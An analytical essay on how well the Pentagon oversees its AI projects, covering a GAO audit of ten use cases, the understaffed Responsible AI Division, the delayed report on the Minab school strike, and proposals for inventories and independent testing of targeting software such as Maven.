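Four officials said none of their project's requirements were aligned with the tenets in the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI. Requirements are the written specifications a tool has to meet. For example, software that ranks targets might be required to show the date of the database entry behind each target. Without that requirement, the developer doesn't have to build this feature and the tester has no reason to check for it.

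Of the ten officials, seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. The three officials' answer may be the most serious one for targeting, because a tool can pass every test and still get worse as the data it reads becomes outdated. At Centcom, some staff had assumed that Maven would detect this problem.

Every component had taken at least one step towards governing its project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, but only seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. The guidance in at least two components may therefore provide for an oversight body without specifying its activities.

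GAO warns against generalising from these ten cases to the whole department. Even if it had chosen them at random, four out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share. The result therefore does not support a claim that 40% of the Pentagon's AI projects ignore its tenets. The ten cases can establish that the gaps exist in large organisations with their own lawyers and testers. Because the officials were describing their own projects, they are more likely to have left problems out than to have invented them.

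The audit is less informative about the war with Iran. Neither Centcom nor the NSA was among the ten, and officials answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, before Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and before anyone used Maven to prepare the strikes on Iran. GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, but the survey answers mostly describe the Pentagon before it started ranking its AI projects by speed.

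Two of the written answers are particularly relevant to targeting. The Marine Corps said the tools for applying the tenets were not available on classified networks, where most of this work happens. The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Deeks had predicted that government lawyers would face this difficulty, and it evidently affects the engineers too.

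### Three people in a division of ten

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help the rest of the department follow the tenets. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for it, including an AI ethicist, but in February 2026 only three were filled. That is one person for every 126 known uses of AI. The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the division mostly writes guidance and trains people, while each service or agency has to apply the tenets to its own projects.

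But the division organises the Responsible AI Working Council, where those services and agencies are supposed to share their experience, and the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had already tried.

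By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. That number is hard to interpret because some of the tasks were probably unimportant. In the department's defence, it had finished more than half of them during two reorganisations. GAO's evidence on staffing is stronger, because the AI office itself had identified further steps it wanted to take but lacked the staff to take them.

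GAO recommended creating a charter for the council that defines its duties and how often it meets, and addressing the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. Officials at the AI office had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring, so the agreement may not ease the shortage soon. EconoTimes reported on 24 October that both recommendations were still open and had no completion date.

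The Pentagon has been slow to act on earlier recommendations it agreed to. In 2022 it accepted all seven recommendations in a GAO report on AI, including one to define who is responsible for what when its organisations work together on AI. GAO still listed that one as open in May 2026. The Pentagon partly accepted another GAO recommendation, on identifying its AI workforce. In August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to do so. A year after that promise, GAO had heard nothing further. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out both recommendations.

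GAO reports that Hegseth's January 2026 strategy changed the meaning of "responsible" to include using models whose terms of use do not restrict lawful military work. The dispute with Anthropic was about such terms, but they do not affect whether anyone tests or monitors a tool. The 2021 tenets still seem to apply. If the Pentagon drops them, an auditor could find a project compliant because its supplier had set no restrictions, even if nobody was monitoring its output.

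### The Minab report after nine months

GAO's audit concerns checks on projects. The Minab school strike is a test of oversight after a mistake, when overseers already know that one occurred and which command was responsible.

The Jerusalem Post reported that the Pentagon began its inquiry in March 2026 and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 19 June the inquiry was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026).

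Three months later they were still waiting, although officials said in October that the report had been all but complete for several months. Sources told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, though the date was not final. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was ongoing. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October about this and other civilian casualties in Iran, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delays "disgraceful". Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, said "We should acknowledge our mistakes".

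Centcom's report did not come out before the elections. It was still unpublished in late November, according to The Atlantic, as cited by the Lebanese news site Lebanon 24, and the Pentagon had apparently not released it by early December.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the report's timing was at least partly political. There are also legitimate reasons to hold back such a report. It probably describes how Centcom chooses targets and where its intelligence comes from, and Trump was still considering new strikes on Iran in late November. Officials may also want to settle any disciplinary cases first. But these reasons are unrelated to an election date, and the Pentagon could still give the full text to the armed services committees, which regularly read classified documents.

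Hegseth also has a personal stake, because he cut the civilian harm mitigation teams before the war and a frank report would have to discuss whether a team might have caught the error. As defence secretary, he can therefore delay publication of findings about his own decisions. The clauses in the defence bill that would force disclosure had not become law.

Judging by the leaks, the investigators found out much of what went wrong, but the process stalled when it came to telling anyone outside. Overseers therefore depend on what a few anonymous officials knew and chose to reveal.

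The Pentagon can finish an inquiry from the first days of this war and share it with bereaved families within nine months. On 1 March, the day after the school strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army briefed at least three of the families in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, and gave the families a report of nearly 400 pages. The parents in Minab have no US senator to press their case, and the Minab inquiry is probably harder because it involves several agencies' intelligence and possible violations of the law of war.

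The Kuwait report, however, is a reason not to expect too much from publication. More than 50 of its pages are blank, according to the Associated Press account in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, although some soldiers had described shortcomings in sworn statements. It recommended no discipline. A US official said the investigators were establishing facts and circumstances, not looking for wrongdoing, which would have required a different kind of inquiry.

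Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, complained to Congress and asked for an outside investigation. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports that he said the military "investigating itself just isn't really working". A Minab report written in the same way could confirm that the database entry was out of date without establishing who should have corrected it.

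### Members of Congress at the gate

The Pentagon has also restricted legislators' visits to Centcom's region. On 3 March Hegseth ordered that congressional trips there would get no military support without his personal approval, according to the Russian site 72news, which relays the same Atlantic article. The rule was still in force in the autumn, when it was harder to defend than in the first week of the war. That autumn the Pentagon refused to let Chris Murphy, a Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, visit al-Udeid air base in Qatar, where Centcom has its regional headquarters. It also turned down Joni Ernst, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, so the refusals were not simply partisan.

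Murphy wanted to see the damage from Iranian attacks on the base before his committee voted on repairs and on another $67 billion for the war. His request was not about Maven, but a legislator who cannot see a damaged runway is unlikely to be shown how officers in the same headquarters approve targets. Such a demonstration might be the quickest way to learn whether those officers open the folders.

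Lawmakers have mostly raised concerns about AI specifically in letters. On 21 September the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that agencies might be putting faster adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, Military Times reported. Once their party takes over the committees in January, it can issue subpoenas, which are much harder to ignore. The Minab report is an obvious first test of whether it will.

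### Inspectors general and the privacy board

An inspector general works inside the agency and can start a review without waiting for a committee to request it. In late 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's AI office was overdue with an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. Without these documents, other parts of the Pentagon did not know what the AI office was responsible for, and there was confusion between it and the chief information officer. The inspectors made two recommendations and had verified that the AI office had completed one of them by the time they issued their report, much faster than GAO usually gets results.

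On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken the law, which requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but she did not reinstate anyone. There is no sign that the AI report contributed to Storch's removal, since Trump dismissed so many inspectors general on the same day. Their successors can carry out the same audits, but they know that a president can remove them without following the procedure and that a court may not reinstate them, which gives them a reason not to criticise one of his priorities.

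The inspectors general of the CIA and the NSA are harder to judge because much of what they write is classified. They may have examined AI-drafted reports in detail, or not at all. The privacy board might have published something about the agencies' counterterrorism work, but it lost its quorum in January 2025. GAO's survey included only two intelligence agencies, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, both part of the Pentagon. For the CIA, the public has little evidence besides the agency's own speeches.

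### One chief and one inventory

Dedicated AI units could make work easier for all of these overseers. An auditor who wants to know which software ranks targets could ask one office for a single list. Maven comes close to this since Feinberg made it a program of record, with a single budget line that Congress can follow.

Even after eight years of central AI offices, the Pentagon has trouble listing the rest of its AI. The figure of 378 is based on the data available, and the AI office was still looking for more. GAO had asked in 2022 for a proper plan for the inventory. In a later report on generative AI, GAO noted that the Pentagon is exempt from the annual AI inventory that civilian agencies must submit.

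Compulsory inventories can still be incomplete and inaccurate. In 2023 only five of 20 civilian agencies gave complete information on every entry, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*. Some listed the same system twice, and two included technology that was not AI. GAO could find these mistakes only because the agencies had submitted lists to check. The Department of Energy produced a better inventory the following year. An inventory therefore helps if a law requires it and somebody outside the unit audits it. For targeting, it would also have to be detailed, because an entry reading only "Maven" would not show whether a language model summarises the target folder or which databases the software reads.

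The argument for a single accountable chief depends on what the chief controls. At the Pentagon, the AI office issues guidance, but the services and agencies carry it out and are supposed to find their own staff and money to do so. Emil Michael, who now oversees the office, has little guarantee that research projects the services pay for will match his priorities, according to a GAO audit described in Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026). If the Army's targeting software fails, he can say the Army ran it, and the Army can say it followed his office's guidance. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon has plenty of leaders but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

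Oversight is easier when the head of an AI unit can withdraw a faulty tool from every command that uses it, and Congress knows this. If the head lacks that power, Congress can question one more official but doesn't get better answers.

### When the builder judges the risk

Officials at the AI office said the Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, "while also streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Its staff are therefore supposed to both insist on tests and remove obstacles, and under Hegseth's strategy a test can count as an obstacle. The division has only three people, so it cannot do much of either job.

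Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would probably see less of a conflict. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". A program that mistakes a clinic for a guardhouse is also a poor tool for destroying missiles, so a builder who cares about results has good reason to test it. Testers who work alongside the engineers can also catch faults before the design is final, which outside auditors can rarely do.

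An AI unit can be relied on to fix the faults it notices. If a tool crashes or proposes a plan that no aircraft could fly, commanders complain and the engineers repair it. But if the tool passes on an outdated label for a building, the missile still hits the coordinates it was given, and the mission looks like a success until somebody counts the dead. A unit judged by how quickly it delivers has little incentive to look for such errors and good reason to hope that nobody else looks for them.

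Independent tests would help. In its guidance, the White House budget office already tells agencies to test AI on data the supplier has not seen, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. The same rule should apply to a government unit that builds its own tools, because its engineers can tune a program to a familiar test too. The people who write the test should report to someone other than the AI chief and be able to block a tool until it passes. The public reports on the NSA's new AI centre do not establish whether anyone there will have that power.

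### Auditors and a moving target

GAO worked on its audit from September 2024 to October 2026. In that time the Pentagon moved the AI office under a new superior, gave it a new head and a new strategy, and went to war using the office's software. The survey answers were at least 14 months old when GAO published them, and the office that GAO had told to write a charter changed its name a month later.

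At the pace Hegseth has set for adopting new commercial models, an auditor who takes two years will always be describing software that staff have already replaced. This is a serious problem for measuring things like how often a model misreads an image, because the error rate may be higher or lower in the current version. It matters less for the gaps GAO found, since a new model does not fill vacant posts or supply missing requirements.

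The reorganisations also delay the remedies. The AI office said it had not filled the vacancies because it was restructuring. Rudd's reorganisation of the NSA could easily leave its compliance staff unsure for months whom they report to.

Rapid change would be less of a problem if overseers could see the systems continuously, as the Dutch inspectors can, instead of sending out surveys and waiting for answers. A central unit makes this easier to arrange because inspectors need access to only one platform instead of dozens. An inspector general with a login to Maven could count this month how many approved targets are based on a database entry that nobody has reviewed in five years.
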